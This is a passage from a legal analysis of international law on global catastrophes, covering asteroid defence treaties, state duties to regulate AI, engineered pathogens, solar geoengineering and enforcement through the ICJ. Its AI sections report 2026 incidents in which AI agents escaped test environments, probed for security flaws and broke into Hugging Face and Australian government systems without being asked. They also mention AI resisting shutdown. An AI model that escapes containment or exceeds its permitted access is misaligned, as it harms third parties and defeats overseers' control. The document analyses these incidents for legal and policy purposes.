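Experts are more evenly divided on the plea of necessity. Green finds it appealing because its strict conditions would limit nuclear explosions to verified emergencies with no other remedy. Koplow thinks that neither necessity nor any other recognised excuse quite fits. He is right that such excuses are uncomfortable to plan around, since a state pleads them after breaking the law and cannot be sure that others will agree. SMPAG's lawyers thought that necessity might apply in some cases if the mission did not seriously impair other states' essential interests. They also thought that a state that requests or supports a mission can hardly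 complain about it later, so broad endorsement beforehand would have legal weight. States that objected or kept silent could still complain.

Koplow favours authorisation by the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can declare a threat to the peace and adopt decisions that bind all members and prevail over other treaties. It could authorise one mission by named states and set limits on the number and type of devices, the timing and the secrecy. It can also act quickly, as it did in 2001, when it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September.

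Green is less confident, because the Council has mostly avoided treating natural disasters as threats to the peace, and he wonders whether approving a nuclear explosion would be consistent with its duty to preserve peace and security. He concludes that it probably could approve one if nothing else would avert the catastrophe, but only as a single, explicit exception. Byers and colleagues have no doubt about the Council's power. The best precedent supports them, since in 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no government had caused it.

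The veto is the more serious problem, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members could block a mission it suspected of being a cover for weapons in space. Such suspicion would be understandable. In 1996 China cited asteroids as a reason to continue its underground nuclear tests, and other governments saw this as a pretext.

The Security Council is also the only existing body that could legally oblige states to help. According to the working group, it can require states to act as well as authorise them. In theory it could order India or Japan to launch a rocket to protect Ethiopia. But it could never order the United States, Russia, China or France to do so against their will, because each has a veto, and these are among the states best able to help. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend action.

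Koplow and Green differ most in what they would accept if all of this failed. Koplow writes that legal commitments should never prevent action truly necessary to save the planet. Green expects governments to reason the same way and fears the result, because no rule would constrain a nuclear power that set the treaties aside.

### Proposals for a treaty

Green therefore proposes a narrow exception to the test ban, agreed in advance. It would apply only to a large asteroid that experts had confirmed to be on course for the Earth, and only to devices launched from the ground. Testing in space would remain illegal. Each mission would need the approval of a qualified majority of the members of a new body of all or most states, and of a qualified majority of independent scientists. He admits that such a body could become deadlocked like the Security Council, but its members could at least settle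 the criteria before an asteroid was on its way. Koplow is wary of amending the treaties, because it is slow and changes them permanently for one emergency. The nuclear powers also seem unlikely to accept that other states could outvote them.

Kendal and colleagues want an agreement on planetary defence as a whole, with some enforceable obligations and some aspirational goals. It would include companies as well as states, put technologies with military uses under both civilian and military oversight, and settle questions of liability. They would leave the Outer Space Treaty unchanged, because reopening it might invite politically motivated changes.

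Kendal and colleagues' most important proposal is that the regions most directly affected by a predicted impact should have a right "to request and receive support". A right to receive support goes well beyond current law and beyond the draft articles on disasters, under which a state that receives a request may refuse it. They do not specify who would have to provide the support. A treaty would have to specify this, for example by obliging every party to pay into a common fund and the parties with rockets to keep a spacecraft ready.

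The idea of such a treaty dates back to at least 2003. *Progress Toward an Asteroid Deflection Treaty* (Covert, 2005) updates a paper from that year on the obstacles to drafting one. Governments have more reason to agree while no asteroid is on its way, since each might need the others' help. In 2025 they lost some of that incentive within weeks, as the map of possible impact points showed that most countries were safe. They may pay more attention in April 2029, when Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres wide, will pass closer to the Earth than many satellites and be visible to the naked eye in much of the world. The General Assembly has declared 2029 the International Year of Asteroid Awareness and Planetary Defence.

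## Artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies

People build AI systems in laboratories that some government could license, inspect or close. A lawyer can therefore point to a state with control over the source of the danger, which nobody could do for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The size of the danger is harder to estimate than an asteroid's, because astronomers can calculate an orbit but no one can calculate the chance that a company will lose control of its AI system. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office, cites a study that rates asteroids and volcanoes as unlikely to end humanity, and the risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war as much less certain.

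### The argument from precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin with two unsolved problems: how people can stay in charge of a system more intelligent than they are (the control problem), and how to give such a system goals that match human interests (the alignment problem). Even a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve that goal. They do not claim that extinction is likely, and they accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all, but they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

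Druzin and colleagues consider precaution a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology include it, and World Trade Organization rules let members restrict food imports provisionally while the evidence is insufficient. In the climate negotiations of 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues think the same is true of AI. Governments can correct a mistaken climate policy, at least in part, but people might not get a second chance to control an AI system that had escaped.

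Precaution can be read as a permission or a duty. As a permission, it lets a state restrict a product without full proof of harm, which helps if another state complains about the restriction under trade law. Druzin and colleagues prefer to read it as a duty. They rely mainly on the law of the sea tribunal's 2011 opinion, under which a state that sponsors a company to mine the deep seabed must heed "plausible indications of potential risks".

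Finally, they join precaution to the right to life. This is practical because courts and committees already hear human rights complaints, while it may be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction over precaution as such. It also brings in private companies, because although human rights law does not bind OpenAI or Google directly, a state must protect people's lives from what companies do. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to dangerous activities such as a rubbish tip near Istanbul, where methane exploded in 1993 and killed 39 people. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life, said that a state which ignored the causes of a violation would be acting too late.

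### How much of the argument holds

The claim about general principles is the weakest step in Druzin and colleagues' argument. They themselves cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle, and a scholar who concluded in 2007 that precaution covered only the environment in general international law. Much of their evidence from other fields comes from European Union courts, whose rulings do not bind other states. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion gives them little support because it treats precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules.

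The argument would lose little if precaution were not a principle in its own right. The same opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence, and the right to life already requires due diligence against threats from private companies. A government that ignored plausible warnings about AI could therefore still breach the right to life. The Human Rights Committee has expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, so extending it to AI requires an analogy. The analogy seems fair, because the reason for acting early is that the harm would be irreversible, whatever its cause.

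Jurisdiction is less of a problem for extinction risks than for risks of smaller disasters. Druzin and colleagues say that a state's duty "clearly" covers any threat to life that originates in its territory, including threats to people abroad. They rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but "clearly" is too strong because the European Court of Human Rights declined to follow that court on climate change. Even so, if a laboratory in the United States created a risk of human extinction, the United States would owe protection to its own residents, and protecting them would protect everyone else. This reasoning does not extend to smaller disasters. If a system developed in California disabled Peru's power grid, most of the people who died would be outside American jurisdiction.

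The right to life is hard to enforce by treaty against the two states with the most advanced AI companies. China has not ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States ratified it with a declaration that its own courts cannot apply the main articles directly. Druzin and colleagues respond that the right to life is also customary law. Custom surely bans arbitrary killing, but it is less certain that it includes a duty to regulate a technology whose dangers experts dispute.

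It is harder to say what counts as a plausible indication of risk. Critics say the evidence is lacking. An American technology lobby, the Chamber of Progress, complained that a California bill on catastrophic AI risks would force developers "to engage in speculative fiction". The law professor John McGinnis argues that governments should discount the threat according to how unlikely it is and wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein still wants governments to choose the cheapest effective response.

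A survey of worried experts would probably not be enough for a careful court, which would also want to know how the harm could happen. The evidence on that point has improved since Druzin and colleagues wrote. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked another company's platform. No government can now dismiss as fiction the possibility of a system getting past its developers' controls, though the incident does not show that AI could kill everybody.

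The right to life also gives governments a reason to promote AI. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages states to use effective systems to improve health and contain epidemics. If a ban delayed a malaria treatment, people would die as a result. States still have a duty to regulate AI, but they have reason to prefer measures that make dangerous experiments safer over measures that stop useful ones.

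### The least a government must do

Druzin and colleagues take the core of the duty from *Budayeva*, the mudslide case, and similar European judgments. It requires a state to keep assessing the risks of a dangerous activity, regulate its licensing, operation, security and supervision, and investigate when something goes wrong. They do not propose specific regulations, but they would like to go further and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the dangers. They concede that international law does not yet put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

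This minimum is easier to meet than their conclusion suggests. Russia lost *Budayeva* because its officials did nothing despite repeated warnings, whereas most governments with large AI companies have taken some action. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and sets duties for others according to their risk. Druzin and colleagues say the Act does not directly confront extinction. This is slightly unfair, because it requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its preamble mentions problems of control.

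The United States has regulated much less. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, though the state passed a narrower law the next year that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A court applying the right to life could find against a government that had neither rules nor inspectors. It would find it much harder to choose between strict and light rules, since the case law leaves the choice of means to the state.

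### A break-in across a border

Several times in 2026, a company in one country tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the agents broke into a government's computers in another country.

The best-known incident was mostly domestic. In mid-July, two OpenAI models left their test environment, which their developers had not anticipated, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had received a report. Fifteen state attorneys general then told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Both companies are headquartered in the United States, so American law could deal with most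 of this.

The Australian case clearly crossed a border. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medicines entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and obtained non-public files. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that, according to officials, the portal held no individual medical records. Agents also got into systems belonging to a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department of Victoria. Nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found similar incidents in which agents on ordinary data tasks began looking for security flaws when their first requests failed.

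OpenAI learned in mid-August that its agents were suspected of breaching Australian government websites, but did not notify Medicare until 10 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the company had only emailed a generic inbox. He made the breaches public on 23 September and called them "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised six days later and promised that its chief strategy officer would appear before the Australian Parliament.

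A state is responsible for a private company's conduct only in narrow circumstances, such as when it directs or controls that conduct or later adopts it as its own. Nobody has suggested that the United States did so here. To show that the United States broke a rule, Australia would have to argue that it failed to take proper care. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires care from states that allow companies to develop agents on their territory, and that this duty covers harm to people and companies abroad as well as to governments.

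### Whether software causes physical harm

The duty of prevention looks like a simpler basis for such a claim than human rights, since states owe it to one another and no victim has to be within anyone's jurisdiction. But the International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. An agent that copies a statistics file in Canberra damages nothing physical. If it switched off the pumps at a waterworks, people would fall ill, but the only link between the laboratory and the waterworks would be instructions sent over the internet. Treating those instructions as physical because they are electrical signals would also bring in a central bank's electronic announcement of a devaluation, although the articles exclude monetary policy.

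The Commission's weapons stockpile is a more useful comparison. Nobody at OpenAI decided to enter the Medicare portal, so the breach is more like an accidental explosion, which the articles cover, than a deliberate firing of the weapons, which they do not. A judge might still find the comparison strained because an AI system, unlike explosives, can look for another way in when the first is blocked.

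The rule in *Corfu Channel* avoids the problem because it covers any act that violates other states' rights. Governments disagree about whether that rule binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included a version of it among voluntary norms of behaviour. The United Kingdom has since said that there is too little state practice to establish a specific customary rule. Australia holds that a state that knows of such an act on its territory and can stop it should take reasonable steps to do so.

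### What Washington knew

The American government was not watching OpenAI's tests as closely as Albania watched the Corfu Strait, and the company itself missed warnings. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes evidence that agents took over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May, two months before the main breach, and tested the site's defences. OpenAI has said that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. That is a criticism of the company, because a state does not automatically know what a company on its territory knows.

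International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes two questions about cause: whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to hold a state responsible. Australia would have trouble proving either. It would need to show that reasonable American rules would have prevented the intrusion, and that the risk was foreseeable in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The harm may also have been too small, because copying unpublished statistics is probably not "significant" harm.

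A similar incident in 2027 would be a different case. Anthropic revealed in July 2026 that its own agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Every government that hosts such laboratories now has reason to know that agents can leave a test and attack third parties, so ignorance would no longer be a good defence under the duty of prevention. If the agents then disabled a hospital, the harm would be significant too.

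### Supervising private laboratories

A government that inspected only finished AI products would have missed the 2026 intrusions, which happened in research environments. The permits and monitoring that the 2001 articles call for must therefore also cover what companies do internally, at least with their most capable systems. Nuclear inspections likewise begin before a reactor sells electricity.

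After the breaches, OpenAI cut these research environments off from the live internet, gave the agents stored copies of web pages instead, and said its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, called for independent controls on agents, telling Smalley and Greig that nobody should rely on the thing they are trying to contain to contain itself. The same point applies to companies, so a careful government would probably want outside inspectors to confirm that the tests are isolated. However, neither custom nor any treaty lists the measures it must take, and it could choose others.

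The rules on warnings are even weaker. No equivalent of the nuclear notification convention required the United States to tell Australia about the agents, and international law did not require OpenAI to do so either. OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had turned the wiki into a message board.

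*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes that governments adopt a common definition of a critical AI incident and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. The definition could include harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to notify the Australian government in August. The article adds that aviation, nuclear power and public health adopted such standards without waiting for treaties, but the nuclear rule on warnings between states came from a treaty that governments adopted after Chernobyl.

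Compensation would be difficult even if fault were clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) points out that a victim of cross-border AI harm must first establish which country's courts and law apply, and then find the responsible company in a supply chain that may run through several countries. Tran examines alternatives such as strict liability and common funds, modelled on the nuclear industry's, but doubts that states competing over AI will easily agree to them.

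### What states have agreed about AI

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024; first published in 2019) found that international law did not govern the development of human-level AI at all. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day, but signing alone does not make them parties. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

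The treaty's purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues object that it does not specifically address extinction. Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI, but only those it thinks are incompatible with these values. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. If AI agents broke into a health agency during a test, the treaty might cover that research, but a party could easily assume that the treaty did not apply until after the break-in.

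The UN has created two AI bodies, neither of which can adopt binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel has forty experts who assess research on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others. The panel could still have legal effects, much as the UN's climate panel has had. In 2025, the International Court of Justice relied on the climate panel's reports for the state of the science. If the AI panel concluded that loss of control over AI was a plausible danger, a government would find it very hard to call the danger unforeseeable.

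At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation. The declaration is soft law, and it describes cooperation as useful without accepting a duty to cooperate. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, again without a treaty.

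The three largest powers have since moved in different directions. Trump's January 2025 order aims to preserve American leadership in AI. In September 2025 his administration told the Security Council that it rejected central control of AI by international bodies, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the UN panel's members. China favours a role for the UN and has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The EU has gone furthest in binding companies, but through its own legislation. This record is poor evidence for a customary duty specific to AI, because the state with the most advanced AI companies has openly opposed international control.

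According to Just Security, more than 300 experts and 90 organisations called for governments to agree first on a few prohibitions, or "red lines", by the end of 2026. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a more detailed treaty. Developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits, and a network of national safety institutes could order them to pause if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would give inspectors a threshold they can measure, which the general rules lack. It would need the consent of the United States and China, since an agreement without them would cover few of the leading laboratories.

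### Engineered pathogens

States have agreed on a red line for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which nearly all states have joined, prohibits developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Under Article IV, each party must also prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. This legally binds states to supervise private laboratories, and AI law contains no equally general duty.

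The Biological Weapons Convention has two weaknesses. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Whether the convention bans work on a pathogen also depends on the work's purpose, so a laboratory that makes a flu virus more contagious in order to design a vaccine does not violate it, however careless its staff are. For accidents, other states have to rely on the duty of prevention and the International Health Regulations. A claim about an escaped virus would avoid the main difficulty of a claim about software, because the physical harm is obvious.

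The dangers of AI and biological weapons overlap, because an AI system could help someone design a pathogen. A state that knowingly let a company release a system that would significantly help people make such weapons would arguably breach Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires states to take "any necessary measures" to prevent their development. No court has considered this argument, but Article IV is the closest that existing treaties come to a duty to regulate a catastrophic use of AI.

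### Reflecting sunlight

Rhodes and Kemp list solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, among the areas that international governance largely or completely neglects. The usual proposal is for aircraft to release sulphur dioxide in the upper atmosphere, where it forms a haze. This would lower temperatures within about a year, but it could also shift rainfall and perhaps weaken the monsoon that farmers in South Asia depend on.

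The duty of prevention applies more readily to solar geoengineering than to AI, because the reflective haze is a physical substance released deliberately, and scientists can foresee at least some of its effects. A government planning to release it might have to consult nearly every other country. But no treaty bans solar geoengineering in general. A 1976 convention prohibits changing the environment as a weapon, which does not cover attempts to limit warming. In 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention called for restraint until the science was adequate, but their decision is not binding and the United States is not a party. In 2024 Switzerland withdrew a proposal for a UN expert group because governments could not agree on its wording.

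The government most likely to be the first to spray a reflective haze into the upper atmosphere is perhaps one whose people are dying in heatwaves. It could say that it was protecting their right to life, and a single large country might be able to pay for the flights. Its plea of necessity would fail if the haze seriously damaged another country's harvests. Stopping suddenly after decades of flights would also be dangerous, because the warming that the haze had hidden would return within a few years. A government that had started without asking other states could then owe them a duty not to stop abruptly.

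## Who can enforce these duties

Suppose a government starts spraying a reflective haze without consulting anyone, and two years later the monsoon fails in South Asia. No international police force enforces these duties, so a country that has lost its harvest has to bring a claim. The country must show that the spraying state broke a rule, that it is itself entitled to complain, and that some court has jurisdiction. To get compensation, it must also show that the haze caused the drought.

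### From a breach to a remedy

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the general rules on claims between states. The International Court of Justice applied these rules to climate damage in 2025, rejecting some governments' argument that the Paris Agreement had replaced them.

A state is responsible if it breaches an obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. If its air force flew the spraying aircraft, attribution is easy. If a private company flew them, the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the company, so the claimant does not have to show that the company was acting for the government. The same would apply to private laboratories working on viruses or AI.

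A state can be responsible for a breach even if it causes no harm. A government that sprayed without assessing the risks would have broken the law even if rainfall stayed normal, and would have to stop. The Court held that a state may also have to revoke the laws or permits that constituted the breach, promise not to repeat it and still perform the original duty. A court could, for example, order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a proper one.

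Compensation does require the claimant to prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own loss. In the climate proceedings, some governments said causation was impossible to prove because so many countries emit greenhouse gases, and others said judges should presume it. The Court rejected both positions. It distinguished whether climate change caused a particular drought or flood, which scientists can often answer, from how much of the damage is due to a particular state, which a court must decide case by case. In the monsoon example, the claimant would have difficulty with the first question, because monsoons also fail without any haze. It would need climate models showing that this failure would have been unlikely without the spraying.

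When many states share responsibility for a harm, an injured state may sue any one of them without suing the rest, and a court can allocate part of the damage to each. If the amount of damage is uncertain, the court may in exceptional cases award a single overall sum. The International Court of Justice did this in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its part in a war where many other forces also did damage. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

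In the climate case, the Court could add that scientists can calculate each state's share of past emissions. They could not do this for a pandemic of unknown origin, or for an AI system assembled from parts made in several countries.

The Court classed climate obligations as *erga omnes* because all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. States that have suffered no loss may therefore demand an end to the breach and reparation on behalf of the victims. The same reasoning should cover the haze, which would spread through the shared atmosphere. It less clearly covers a duty to warn one country about an asteroid.

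Even when a state is entitled to complain, the International Court of Justice can decide the case only if both sides have consented to its jurisdiction. About 75 states have accepted its jurisdiction in general terms, many with exceptions. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Other states have consented through clauses in particular treaties, but the Outer Space Treaty has no such clause, and the one in the climate convention binds only the very few parties that have opted in. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the Court held that consent is still required when a rule is *erga omnes*, meaning owed to the international community as a whole.

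### The Gambia sues over the Rohingya

The Genocide Convention does have a clause that sends disputes to the Court, and in November 2019 The Gambia used it against Myanmar. Two years earlier, Myanmar's army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The Gambia, in West Africa, had not been harmed, but it had the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

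In its objections, Myanmar argued that only a state "specially affected" by a breach could sue (International Court of Justice, 2022). Bangladesh best fitted this description, but it had opted out of the Court's jurisdiction when it joined the Convention. The judges rejected the argument by fifteen votes to one. They reasoned that every party has an interest in seeing the others comply, and that if the law required a special interest, often nobody could sue. This is because a government that commits genocide usually does so against its own population.

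On 19 November 2026 the Court decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for committing the crime. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that Myanmar must allow refugees to return safely and voluntarily, help to reunite families, and pay compensation where it cannot restore what they lost. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) adds that Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done and to propose compensation for the rest. The Court has not fixed an amount.

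The order on reparation is the part of the judgment that matters most for other dangers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) points out that the Court had never before ordered restitution or compensation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. When the International Law Commission included this remedy in its 2001 articles, it admitted that it was partly developing the law, and states had hardly used the remedy since. The Court has now put it into practice, but with limits. It refused The Gambia's request that Myanmar give citizenship to all Rohingya.

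The judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar would help a state that wanted to sue on behalf of, for example, the victims of a laboratory leak, if the obligation concerned was owed to all. But the Genocide Convention gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction in that case, and most treaties that deal with global catastrophes have no similar provision. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, a state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

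Myanmar's compliance is also uncertain. The Court cannot enforce its own judgments. The UN Charter allows the winning state to turn to the Security Council, but Human Rights Watch notes that the Council has never used its power to enforce a judgment. When Nicaragua asked it to enforce the 1986 judgment against the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution.

### The Marshall Islands and the missing dispute

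The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear powers for failing to negotiate disarmament, a duty the Court had unanimously affirmed in 1996. According to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017), the Marshall Islands wanted a declaration that these states were in breach and an order to comply within a year. It did not ask for compensation. These cases may be the best test so far of whether a small state can enforce a duty to cooperate against a global catastrophe before it happens.

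Six of the nine cases never started because China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction and did not consent to it, as Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explains. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had to answer.

On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed these three cases too, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president, Ronny Abraham, used his casting vote against the Marshall Islands, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). The votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports. The Court never examined whether any of the three states had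 negotiated in good faith.

The majority held that a dispute exists only if the state being sued was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the other side opposed its position. The Marshall Islands had told an international conference in Mexico in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority thought this statement too general, since it named no country and did not specify what any state had done wrong. The United Kingdom had not attended the conference. The Marshall Islands also relied on the two governments' opposing votes on disarmament resolutions at the UN, but the majority replied that a resolution may contain many propositions, so a vote on it does not show a government's view of each.

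The Court ended a serious case on formal grounds. The applications made clear that the parties disagreed, and the Marshall Islands could in principle have sent a letter stating its complaint and filed again. Mohammed Bedjaoui, whose casting vote had decided the 1996 opinion, sat as the judge chosen by the Marshall Islands and dissented. Peter Tomka thought there was a dispute but still voted against hearing the British case, because he believed the Court could not judge one state's part in disarmament talks without the other nuclear powers. His objection is harder to answer than the majority's, because negotiation takes several parties and a state accused of failing to cooperate can always say that the others would not have agreed.

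The Court has since relaxed its test for whether a dispute exists. In the 2022 judgment it held that a state's silence may count as rejecting a claim, since otherwise a government could avoid a lawsuit by not responding. The Gambia had sent Myanmar a diplomatic note one month before it sued and received no reply. But the Marshall Islands could no longer rely on this ruling against the United Kingdom, because in 2017 the British government changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless all the other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also take part.

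### Claims before the harm

Under the classic formula from a 1928 judgment about a factory in Poland, reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". That aim is reasonable for a factory, but if a virus from a poorly run laboratory killed a billion people, no state could pay for the damage, and the responsible government might no longer exist. After human extinction there would be no claimant or court. Governments have little reason to fear a judgment that would come only after such a disaster, so enforcement has to work beforehand.

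Whether a state can bring a claim before harm occurs depends on how one reads the duty to prevent it. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility provide that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and the Court applied this rule to genocide in 2007. If the duty to prevent cross-border harm worked the same way, no state could bring a claim about the laboratory until the virus had escaped. The 2025 opinion supports a better reading, because the Court said that a state that fails to exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act whether or not harm results. But the Court was discussing climate change, which had already caused damage. A cautious lawyer would therefore rely first on duties that a state can breach before any harm occurs, such as the duties to assess the risk and notify other countries. Uruguay breached duties of this kind in *Pulp Mills*,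 although Argentina could not prove any pollution.

A full case is also slow. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment. In the meantime, the Court can order provisional measures if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights in dispute, and it held in 2001 that such orders are binding. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia sued, all seventeen judges ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts and to report back within four months, according to *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*, a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat. The order also required Myanmar to preserve evidence. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that the Court found in 2026 that Myanmar had not done so.

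Provisional measures suit dangers that are already visible. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to stop the Sellafield plant in 2001 because it saw no urgency, and a judge could easily reach the same conclusion about a laboratory with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster. The chance is the same today as it will be next year, so the danger may not seem urgent at any particular time. A court might instead hold that it requires a lower probability when the harm would be irreparable, much as the duty of prevention does, but no international court has yet adopted that rule.

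The best precedent is a dispute over atmospheric nuclear tests. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the Court to stop France from testing bombs in the South Pacific, and the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory. France did not appear, carried on testing, and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974. But that year it also announced that it would move its tests underground, and the Court closed the case because the applicants had got what they wanted. It is hard to say how much the litigation contributed to France's decision, since France was also under heavy diplomatic pressure.

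An advisory opinion does not require the consent of the states concerned. A majority in the General Assembly could ask the Court what states must do about AI systems that might escape control, or about an asteroid, and the United States or China could not block the request. The climate opinion took a little over two years from request to delivery, which is fast for a court but may be too slow for an asteroid discovered late. Specialised agencies have less freedom than the Assembly to request opinions. In 1996 the Court declined to answer a question from WHO about the legality of using nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's field.

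Treaties can also set up committees that watch for breaches without waiting for a complaint. The Paris Agreement has one, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the Court found that it cannot settle disputes or provide remedies. The International Atomic Energy Agency is stronger, because its inspectors enter nuclear sites and its board can report a state to the Security Council. It can act before an accident happens or a state builds a bomb, and a laboratory inspectorate would need the same power.

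### Pressure without a judge

Where no court has jurisdiction, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means it suspends an obligation it owes the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer complies. For example, a country that lost its harvest because of another state's spraying might withdraw trade concessions from that state. It could not use force or violate human rights, and its response would have to be proportionate. Countermeasures favour states with large economies, and the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility leave open whether states that were not injured may take them too. If they may not, their right to complain about a breach would often let them do no more than protest.

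Many lawyers would reply that governments follow international rules mostly because other governments cite them in negotiations, domestic judges apply them and ministries write them into regulations. The International Court of Justice seemed to take a similar view of its own climate opinion, describing the role of international law as "important but ultimately limited" and hoping that its conclusions would guide "social and political action".

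Events since the opinion give this reply moderate support. The General Assembly's resolution of May 2026 asks the Secretary-General to report on how to advance compliance, according to ABC Color's *La ONU respalda resolución para que los estados cumplan obligaciones climáticas* (2026). TAG24's *UN General Assembly passes resolution reinforcing nations' climate change obligations* reports that Vanuatu's draft would have created an international register of climate damage, which could have supplied evidence for later claims, but that the register was dropped during the negotiations. The final text still recalls that a state in breach may owe full reparation.

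The resolution's opponents seem to have expected it to have an effect. The Trump administration had urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw it, according to an Associated Press account cited by The Indian Express, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait proposed amendments to weaken it. Yet the opinion changed little at the climate talks in Belém, where any one country could keep it out of the final text, so it seems to have more influence where a majority can decide.

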